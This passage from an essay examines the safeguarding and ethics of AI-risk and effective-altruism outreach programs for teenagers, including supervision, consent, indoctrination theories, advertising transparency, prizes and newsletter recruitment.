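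The overseas check would matter for camps like ESPR, which can draw staff from several countries. But a records check finds only what the authorities have recorded. At the time of ESPR 2017, CFAR knew of no abuse allegations against the man it let assist, and its best warnings were its staff's impressions of him and his old writing. References and an internet search might therefore have been more useful than a records check. CFAR later adopted policies to make it easier for staff to veto an invitation without first having to win an argument.

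Staffing is harder when counselors are close in age to participants. The Atlas fellow who became a junior counselor was teaching within weeks of being a student, and the counselor at ESPR in 2017 had been a participant the year before. Young staff can be easier to talk to, but may find it awkward to enforce rules on recent peers. Participants can also be adults, as at the camps advertised in *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo*, which brought minors together with people several years older. The Sutton Trust applies its procedures to all participants, including those over 18, which avoids having two sets of rules at one event. A camp may still need separate sleeping areas for minors, since it is unlikely to run background checks on its 20-year-old students.

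Atlantic Health advises parents to ask how many children each counselor looks after, and says fewer is better. It also helps to ask when the figure applies. A camp with 30 students and ten staff has three students per adult, but if only two adults are on duty at night, it has 15. Instructors who are in the building but busy preparing classes provide little supervision.

Rules on private contact are especially awkward for programs that rely on mentoring and one-on-one conversations, because banning private conversations would remove much of what students value. At a camp, staff can instead hold one-on-one conversations where others can see them. Online, a mentor can use an account that the organization controls, keep written messages in a channel that a second adult can read, and decline to continue conversations on a personal account.

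Some online providers go further. The *Online Safeguarding Policy* (2024) of Role Models, a company that runs courses for children, lets staff disable the chat, turn off a participant's camera and sound, or remove them from the meeting. The company records every session and deletes the recording after a month. These measures would work well for Leaf's seminars but wouldn't cover private messages between participants. According to STEM Learning, students on Leaf's 2024 AI course kept access to its Discord channel after the five weeks ended. Continued access helps students stay friends, but someone has to moderate the channel long after the seminars stop, and existing members become adults while new ones join at 15.

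Apart Research requires a parent's written permission before a minor takes part. The parent must first be told clearly what the program and its mentoring involve, how students are supervised, and when the organization is and isn't responsible. The Department of Energy's *Parents and Families*, a page for an American youth AI challenge, also requires a parent's permission before technical experts can mentor a student. For a residential camp, parents should also specify who may take their child off the site. With such a rule, a director could have refused the Burning Man request immediately, without judging the man who made it.

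Parents may assume that somebody else has already checked the program. An article by the Perse School in Britain reported that two of its teachers told four pupils about Atlas, and that all four won places before the first summer program had run. The teachers could judge whether the program suited the pupils, but there was no earlier camp they could ask about. STEM Learning, which listed Leaf's course, states that it doesn't endorse the providers in its directory and isn't responsible for what they deliver.

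Students need to know whom to tell if something goes wrong. 5Rights Foundation's *Your Safety at 5Rights*, a guide for young people who work with the children's rights charity, names two trained safeguarding leads for concerns about staff. It promises that nobody will get into trouble for speaking up, but warns that staff may have to share information if someone is at risk. The warning may put off a few students, but students who expected complete secrecy would have more reason to feel betrayed if staff shared what they said.

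The people who receive a report also need to know what to do with it. CFAR's panel had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners, so it could easily miss a pattern. Teenage Cancer Trust has a *2026 Safeguarding Policy* (2026) and separate policies on allegations against staff, whistleblowing and working alone. A ten-day camp may not need that many documents, but it needs to decide in advance who handles a complaint about the director.

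The 5Rights Foundation helps students in distress find support, and it links to free, confidential helplines by country. A program that teaches extinction risk would also have to prepare its seminar leaders, since they are likely to be the first to notice a student's distress. A 20-year-old leader who is worried about AI could make that distress worse by responding with more arguments. It would be better to stop discussing the topic, ask how the student is sleeping and eating, and pass the concern to a trained adult the same day. If the student may be in danger, that adult should involve the parents or local emergency services, unless contacting the parents would itself put the student at risk.

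### Online and residential risks

At a residential camp, adults and students share a building day and night, often far from the students' families. An adult has many chances to be alone with a student, and could try to take a student away, as in 2017. Staff also deal with illness, alcohol and students who barely sleep. But they see each student every day, so they may notice if someone stops eating or avoids a particular instructor.

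An online student is usually at home, and a mentor in another country can't easily meet them in person. Leaf and Non-Trivial therefore avoid the risks of dormitories and travel, but their staff see very little of what happens to students. A student who finds the material frightening can turn off the camera and leave without anyone knowing why, and an adult can contact students privately without colleagues noticing. According to Teenage Cancer Trust, under British government guidance, organizations that work with young people online should build safeguarding into every platform they use. Leaf would need to do this for its Discord server as well as its seminar.

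Safeguarding also depends on the number of students. A camp director can get to know thirty students personally, but Leaf taught 368 in one winter, which would mean more than 70 seminar groups of five. Its staff would have to rely on seminar leaders to report concerns, and could check on groups that reported none by joining a few calls unannounced.

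## The ethics of recruiting minors to a cause

A program can treat students unfairly even if it keeps them all safe. Critics of outreach to teenagers worry that adults will use young people's trust to win them over to a cause before they can judge it for themselves.

1. Teenagers are more impressionable than adults.
2. The programs aim to shape students' values and careers.
3. Organizers have power over students because they offer prestige, money and friendship.
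4. The programs therefore risk changing what students believe and plan without engaging their judgment.

The critics' premises also apply to an inspiring physics teacher at a selective school. Her students are young, she hopes some of them will become physicists, and she writes their university references, yet few people would object to her. Critics therefore also need to show that a program uses its influence differently from how a good teacher does.

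### How far the premises hold

Psychologists such as Laurence Steinberg have found that by about 16, most people reason roughly as well as adults when they are calm and have time to think, but self-control under emotional pressure and resistance to peers take longer to mature. This suggests that students are more impressionable at a residential camp, where they may be short of sleep and surrounded by new friends who admire the same instructor, than when they read about AI at home. Much of this research measures risky behavior, such as how people drive in a simulator, so it is only indirect evidence about how teenagers respond to a cause.

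Some supporters of outreach accept that age matters but don't see it as a reason to limit their work. The Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team wrote in *Running an EA outreach project involving high school* (2021) that work with high school students carries risks that are rarer or absent with adults. The team wanted organizers to track and reduce those risks, but thought they seldom justified delaying or shrinking a project. Another supporter counted impressionability as an advantage, writing that a recruiter of a given quality might find teenagers "easier to convert" than adults, since it takes less knowledge to impress them.

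The former ESPR student who praised the camp thought that teenagers were more vulnerable to adults they respect, but that the same was true of university students to a lesser degree. If so, organizers should take more care with a 14-year-old than with a 19-year-old, even within a single program such as Non-Trivial, which accepts both.

Leaf and Non-Trivial openly aim to influence students' careers. Leaf wanted students to explore important problems "rather than just defaulting to family- or status-driven careers". But a program can change students' plans without changing their values. A student who already wants to save lives may switch from surgery to pandemic prevention after learning how little governments spend on it. Since Leaf selects for altruism, many of its students probably already want to help others when they arrive.

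Organizers have power over students. They can offer a place that nearly nine in ten applicants don't get, along with thousands of dollars, clever friends and an introduction to the next program. A school has more formal power, because students must attend and teachers grade them. But inspectors, governors and parents can usually find out what a school teaches, while a small nonprofit's seminars probably get few outside visitors.

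### From teaching to indoctrination

Suppose a seminar leader discusses with her students the argument that AI could cause human extinction. She is teaching if she explains the argument and its weak points so that they can assess it, and persuading if she tries to convince them that it is correct. She is recruiting if she asks them to apply for an AI safety fellowship. Recruiting may require no persuasion if the students already agree. She is indoctrinating them if she leaves them with a belief that they can't properly question, although philosophers disagree about what makes teaching count as indoctrination.

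A program leader could teach, persuade and recruit in the same hour, and her students might not notice when she moves from one to another. She can help by saying when she is giving her own opinion, and by saving any invitation to a fellowship for a separate conversation.

Supporters of outreach have disagreed about whether to talk about "converting" students. After the remark about recruiter quality, one reader recommended avoiding the word because it could make people uncomfortable and hurt the movement's reputation. The writer replied that it was concise and standard in marketing. But marketers usually mean a specific action, such as a purchase, and readers pointed out that without one the word suggests religious conversion. One warned that using it about high schoolers was especially dangerous, given the cults and near-cults that had formed in communities close to effective altruism. Another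 worried more that policing language would discourage outreach.

The dispute over wording is partly about what counts as success, though a different word wouldn't change how an organizer treats students. An organizer who counts conversions has failed with a student who understands the argument for AI risk and rejects it. The same student could be a success by the standard of one participant in the discussion, who preferred to give people information that helps them make better decisions "by their own lights".

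### Four accounts of indoctrination

Philosophers have defined indoctrination by the teacher's aim, the content taught, the teaching method or the outcome. Leaf's AI course is a useful test case for these definitions because it lasts five weeks and some of its graduates receive referrals to further programs.

In an essay in the philosophical collection *Concepts of indoctrination*, J. P. White held that a teacher indoctrinates by intending students to believe something so firmly that nothing will shake the belief. Leaf doesn't appear to have this aim. It says it wants students to explore and make better decisions, and it has asked applicants for their objections to effective altruism. The referrals show that it hopes some students will continue, but hoping a student applies for a fellowship is different from wanting them never to doubt. White's account is hard to apply because outsiders can't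 observe intentions. A well-meaning leader who has never heard a good objection might also leave students unable to imagine one.

Other accounts define indoctrination by what is taught. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, describes one in which teaching becomes indoctrination when it promotes an ideology, meaning a set of connected values and rigid beliefs about how the world is or should be. Specification gaming isn't an ideology, since a student can watch a program do it, but longtermism comes closer to being one. On this account, whether Leaf's course counts as indoctrination would depend on how its leaders present longtermism, as correct or as a view that some people hold.

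The content account also seems to condemn too much. Ranalli points out that a civics class that teaches why democracy is just would count as indoctrination. A defender could limit the charge to false or unjustified ideologies, but people would then have to settle whether the worry about AI is justified before deciding whether the course indoctrinates anyone.

According to the method account, indoctrination means getting students to believe something without enabling them to evaluate it. Leaf's discussions and problem sheets count in its favor by this standard. Its lesson titles are less consistent. "Could AI wipe out humanity?" leaves the answer open, while "AI risks aren't (just) science fiction" states a conclusion. "Choose your next adventure in AI Safety" apparently offers students a choice, but only within the field.

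Teaching students to answer objections doesn't rule out indoctrination either. Ranalli describes students who learn arguments for God's existence along with rebuttals to the usual challenges. They can reason about their belief, but many people would still call them indoctrinated. Leaf has a lesson on whether people could simply unplug a dangerous AI. If a student replies that most AI systems depend on power stations that people control, a good leader will consider whether the student has found a weakness in the argument rather than going straight to the prepared answer.

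Finally, the outcome account defines indoctrination as teaching that makes students dogmatic, so that they ignore or dismiss relevant challenges to their beliefs. On this account, the same course could indoctrinate one student and educate another. The Leaf graduate who criticized effective altruism in a student newspaper was evidently not dogmatic about it, but one example doesn't show how the other graduates think. Ranalli adds that some dogmatism seems harmless, as when a child firmly believes that the Earth is round and never studies the case for a flat one. The question of extinction from AI is different because well-informed people disagree about it, so a student who dismisses every doubt has missed part of the subject.

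A referral is not in itself indoctrination under any of these accounts, but referrals matter more in a sequence. A student might take Leaf's course, get a partner's newsletter every month, join Non-Trivial and then enter a university group whose members already know them. Even if each step is fair, the student could reach 20 having discussed AI almost entirely with people who agree about it. Some philosophers therefore judge the whole "complex system of teaching" around a student rather than single lessons, according to *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026). For most 16-year-olds, that system also includes school, parents and the news, which reduces the influence of a 25-hour course.

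In the essay, Sonia Maria Pavel doubts that any definition can separate indoctrination from education. She argues that all teaching shapes students in ways they can't fully examine, and that even a classroom with bare walls influences them. Her first course in political philosophy changed the direction of her life, and she suspects this had more to do with being impressed by Socrates than with any reasoned decision. She thinks people who accuse one another of indoctrination are often avoiding a harder argument about what students should learn. For Leaf's critics and supporters, that argument would be about whether extinction from AI is plausible enough to teach to 15-year-olds, and how much time it deserves.

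### The right to an open future

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights that adults must hold in trust for them. A ten-year-old can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate the child's future right to choose by removing the options before then. Feinberg called this the child's right to an open future.

Feinberg's test case was *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) presents it as a case in which a 15-year-old had no right to decide on her own education. Leaf admits students as young as 15, but its course takes about five hours a week and they stay in school. Its referrals give them more options, which they can ignore. By Feinberg's open-future standard, the course looks far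 better than leaving school at 14.

Some advice could still close off options. A student who gives up a place at medical school because advanced AI might arrive by 2030 will find it hard to become a doctor if the forecast is wrong. Good advice can keep more options open for students who have not yet chosen a degree, but bad advice also does them more damage.

Every serious choice closes some options, so adults can't simply maximize a child's options. Feinberg's answer was to work with the tendencies the child already has. A student who loves programming and learns about AI safety research is following an existing interest, unlike one who loves medicine and abandons it out of guilt.

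Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that children have no such distinctive right. He thinks that claims based on it, where justified, follow from children's interests or from other rights that few people dispute. On this view, judging Leaf's course means asking directly whether it benefits the student. Accurate information, practice in argument and new friends count in its favor, while distress or a badly chosen degree would count against it. A benefit to the field of AI safety would count only if the student shared in it.

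### What advertisements tell students

Leaf and Non-Trivial have described themselves differently to different readers. Non-Trivial told job applicants in late 2023 that its mission centered on existential risks. In its 2026 school flyer, Leaf promised to prepare students to have a positive impact at university and at work, and to help them with college and job applications. The flyer mentioned neither existential risk nor effective altruism, although a student quoted in it referred to AI safety. The table compares these texts with four others.

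| Text | Intended readers | Main appeal | Description of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM Learning's notice for Leaf, 2024 | British students | Making a difference; university applications and interviews | Existential risks from AI; a podcast on effective altruism |
| Leaf's flyer, 2026 | Students | Positive impact; college and job preparation | "Steering powerful technology toward good" |
| *Leaf Summer 2026* | People interested in effective altruism | Tackling global challenges | Filed under "Building effective altruism" |
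| TeenLife's listing for Non-Trivial, 2023 | High school students | A $500 scholarship and larger awards | Making AI safe, reducing nuclear threats, preventing pandemics |
| Non-Trivial's job advertisement, 2023 | Adults | Work on its mission | "Existential risks like advanced AI" |
| Non-Trivial's fundraising page | Parents | Selectivity and university admissions | "Humanity's biggest challenges" |

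The notice on STEM Learning shows that Leaf can appeal to ambition and still be open about its subject. The notice included the phrase "boost your UCAS/CV" (UCAS is the British university application service), but it also mentioned existential risks. TeenLife's *$500 scholarship to start solving the world's most pressing problems* had money in its title and included concrete examples of the projects. Students could learn what the program was about from either one.

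The 2026 flyer's headline didn't mention extinction, which is partly excusable because the flyer advertised all four of Leaf's courses and a headline about extinction would have misled most applicants. But the website that published *Leaf Summer 2026*, which covers the same cohort, classed it as a way to increase engagement with effective altruism. That label might surprise a parent who had seen only the flyer.

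Leaf made a similar choice earlier, when Harris did not mention effective altruism on the web pages for two of its 2023 programs but, for transparency, described it on the organization's "About" page and in its answers to common questions. A careful applicant could find it there, but a 16-year-old who clicks through from a school email may read only the program page. One sentence on that page would inform more applicants than a full explanation elsewhere.

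Parents, too, may read mostly about prestige. On its fundraising page, Non-Trivial tells them that their child learns alongside "truly exceptional peers" and that 57 percent of its participants attend Ivy League or top-ten universities. The page lists an acceptance rate of 0.75 percent, although 450 fellows from just over 40,000 applicants would be about 1.1 percent. It doesn't mention existential risk. Parents who donate because of the admissions figures may not know which problems the organization once considered most pressing.

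### Scholarships and prizes

A scholarship may allow a student who would otherwise spend the summer working to join Non-Trivial, but it can also attract students who have little interest in the subject. The University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez posted a notice for the fellowship under the title *$500 Scholarship Opportunity* (2024), so its students saw the amount before learning what the program was about.

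Harris suspects that a financial incentive makes paid advertising far more effective with high school students. His paid campaign for a Leaf history course, mostly on Instagram, went badly, while Non-Trivial and Atlas had much more success. Technical problems with his account explain part of the difference, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of money.

A student can take the $500, hear the arguments and still reject them all. A prize is more likely to affect what students say, because somebody has to decide which project deserves it. McIntyre planned to judge Non-Trivial's first projects on their progress, promise and presentation. A judge who thinks AI is the most important problem may see more promise in an AI project than in an equally good one on rural bus services. Non-Trivial later changed its rubric to favor no cause, but judges still have their own opinions.

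For its 2026 fellowship, Leaf and Non-Trivial advertised $1,000 project grants and $10,000 scholarships. Suppose a fellow believes that switching their project from buses to AI would raise their chance of a $10,000 award from 2 to 5 percent. The switch would raise their expected award by $300. That may not matter to a student from a rich family, but it could be more than a month's wages for a parent in a poor country. Organizers could reduce the pressure to choose AI by drawing judges from several fields and dividing more of the money equally.

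### Newsletter sign-ups

Non-Trivial and Leaf say a question on their application forms brought more than 15,000 newsletter subscriptions to six organizations, including 80,000 Hours, in 2026. At the value Leaf put on the winter subscriptions, 15,000 would be worth roughly $70,000 to $160,000 to those organizations. The two groups received about 11,300 applications in Leaf's winter and summer rounds and for Research Foundations, an average of about 1.3 subscriptions per application. If every form offered all six newsletters, applicants accepted about 22 percent of the offers, which suggests that many considered the question and declined at least some.

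The newsletter sign-ups could still be unfair. An applicant who wants a place may say yes to seem keen, even if staff never look at the answer. The organizers could avoid this by asking after admissions decisions are made, or by stating next to the question that the answer won't affect an applicant's chances. They could also describe each newsletter in a sentence, since a 15-year-old may not recognize a name like 80,000 Hours.

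European data protection law requires people to consent by a clear action, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Countries in the European Union can choose any age from 13 to 16 as the age when young people may consent to online services for themselves, and Britain chose 13. A form valid for a 15-year-old in London may therefore need a parent's approval in a country that chose 16.

Newsletters reach far more teenagers than the courses do. By late 2023, Non-Trivial's newsletter had more than 110,000 subscribers, though many may have been adults, while only 161 fellows graduated that year. Most subscribers had never been Non-Trivial students and had no seminar leader to answer their doubts. But an email is easier to ignore than a mentor, so each reader probably feels much less pressure.

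### Replies to the objection

Supporters reply that students apply freely, choose their own projects and can leave. Non-Trivial describes its participants' research as "self-directed". This is a good answer to comparisons with a compulsory school assembly, but it is weaker if the advertisement left out something an applicant would have wanted to know. Ranalli also cites the philosophers Callan and Arena, who point out that some victims of indoctrination enter the setting voluntarily. Leaving is also harder in some programs than in others. An online student can log off, but a student at a camp in Somerset may need a new flight, a parent's help and the courage to tell thirty friends.

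They also point out that many other institutions recruit the young. The comparisons help, but each has limits.

| Recruiter | Where the comparison holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | They use prestige and scholarships to attract teenagers | A degree is useful in many careers, whatever the student believes |
| Companies | They offer internships and money to promising students | Students know that an employer wants workers |
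| Armies | They offer young people purpose, pay and close friendships | Recruits sign binding contracts and may face combat; AI safety programs require neither |
| Churches | They offer values that can guide a whole life | Parents often choose the church and know what it teaches |
| Political campaigns | They ask young volunteers to act on a contested view | Campaigns have visible opponents who put the other side |

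Universities also sell courses to high school students. The University of Chicago charges $8,900 for one three-week residential summer course open to grades 9 to 11, though students can apply for financial aid. A family that pays that much is likely to ask what the course covers. Parents have less reason to ask this about a free program, which makes it more important for the organizers to tell them.

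These comparisons can't show that recruiting minors is acceptable, because someone who thinks armies shouldn't recruit 16-year-olds won't be reassured that a camp uses similar methods. In an online debate about outreach, one person argued that teenagers would otherwise absorb other people's values, so effective altruists might as well share theirs carefully. Another answered that teenagers don't normally encounter such strong and deliberate influence, and that the values of effective altruism are "more totalizing" than most. Effective altruism can affect a person's career, donations and diet, while a chess club takes up one evening a week. But many religions also affect how people live to this extent, and most societies let them teach children.

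The strongest reply is that saying nothing also affects students' choices. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a Gallup finding that 16 percent of current US college students had changed their major because of AI. An adult who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, and doesn't tell a student choosing a degree, leaves that student to decide without information the adult considers important.

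Children's rights support this reply up to a point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, most countries, though not the United States, have ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes a child's best interests a primary consideration. The convention also gives children a right to seek information and to have adults take their views seriously, so a 16-year-old who asks whether AI could kill everyone deserves an honest answer.

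A duty to inform students doesn't justify selecting the most talented, awarding prizes or passing on students' email addresses, because a public lecture would inform them without any of these. The duty also requires organizers who describe the danger to include the best reasons for doubting it.

### Five tests for a program

Parents, teachers and donors can test whether a program is fair without first settling whether AI is dangerous or what counts as indoctrination. They could apply the following tests equally to a camp on AI risk, a church camp or a camp run by an AI company.

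| Test | How to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | Compare the student advertisement with the job advertisements and grant applications | Donors learn of a goal that applicants don't |
| Strong opposing readings | Ask a well-known critic whether the reading list includes the critic's best argument | Only supporters describe the objections |
| No reward for agreement | Compare prizes and referrals for students who reach different conclusions | Skeptics do good work and rarely advance |
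| Informed parents | Ask parents what the program hopes their child will do next | Parents can describe only the university benefits |
| Easy exit | Ask students who left what happened afterward | Staff press them to return or keep contacting them |

Some university courses show how organizers could include opposing views. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes a syllabus for students who might never have heard of effective altruism. It combines AI safety with philosophy and with the study of science, technology and society. A scholar in that last field might ask who gains when companies describe their products as dangerously powerful. A high school program could assign an essay that raises this question in its first week, before students have a sense of what their new friends believe.

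It is harder to test whether a program rewards students for agreeing with it, because a skeptical student's project may lose on quality. An outsider could ask a researcher to write ten pairs of short project reports. The two reports in each pair would be equally well reasoned but reach opposite conclusions about AI risk. The program's judges would then score all twenty in mixed order, without knowing the purpose. If they gave an average of 8 out of 10 to the reports concluding that the risk is serious and 6.5 to the others, students would have a reason to agree with the judges, regardless of the official rubric.

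Parents should know who runs the program, what it hopes students will do and who will contact students afterward, even though some parents will object to any career they didn't choose and a student may want to explore an idea privately before discussing it at home. Informing parents doesn't mean giving them control over what a 17-year-old believes. It lets them ask their child about the program, which is one of the simplest ways for a teenager to hear another opinion.

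Programs need little effort or money to make leaving easy. Columbia University Effective Altruism let members of an AI reading group leave after the second week if they couldn't commit the time or didn't think it suited them, and told them in advance that this was no problem. This also helped the members who stayed, because they were in a group of people who wanted to be there. A program for teenagers could do the same, and could remove students from its newsletters, Discord server and alumni database after a single request. A residential camp could promise before anyone travels to pay for an early trip home.
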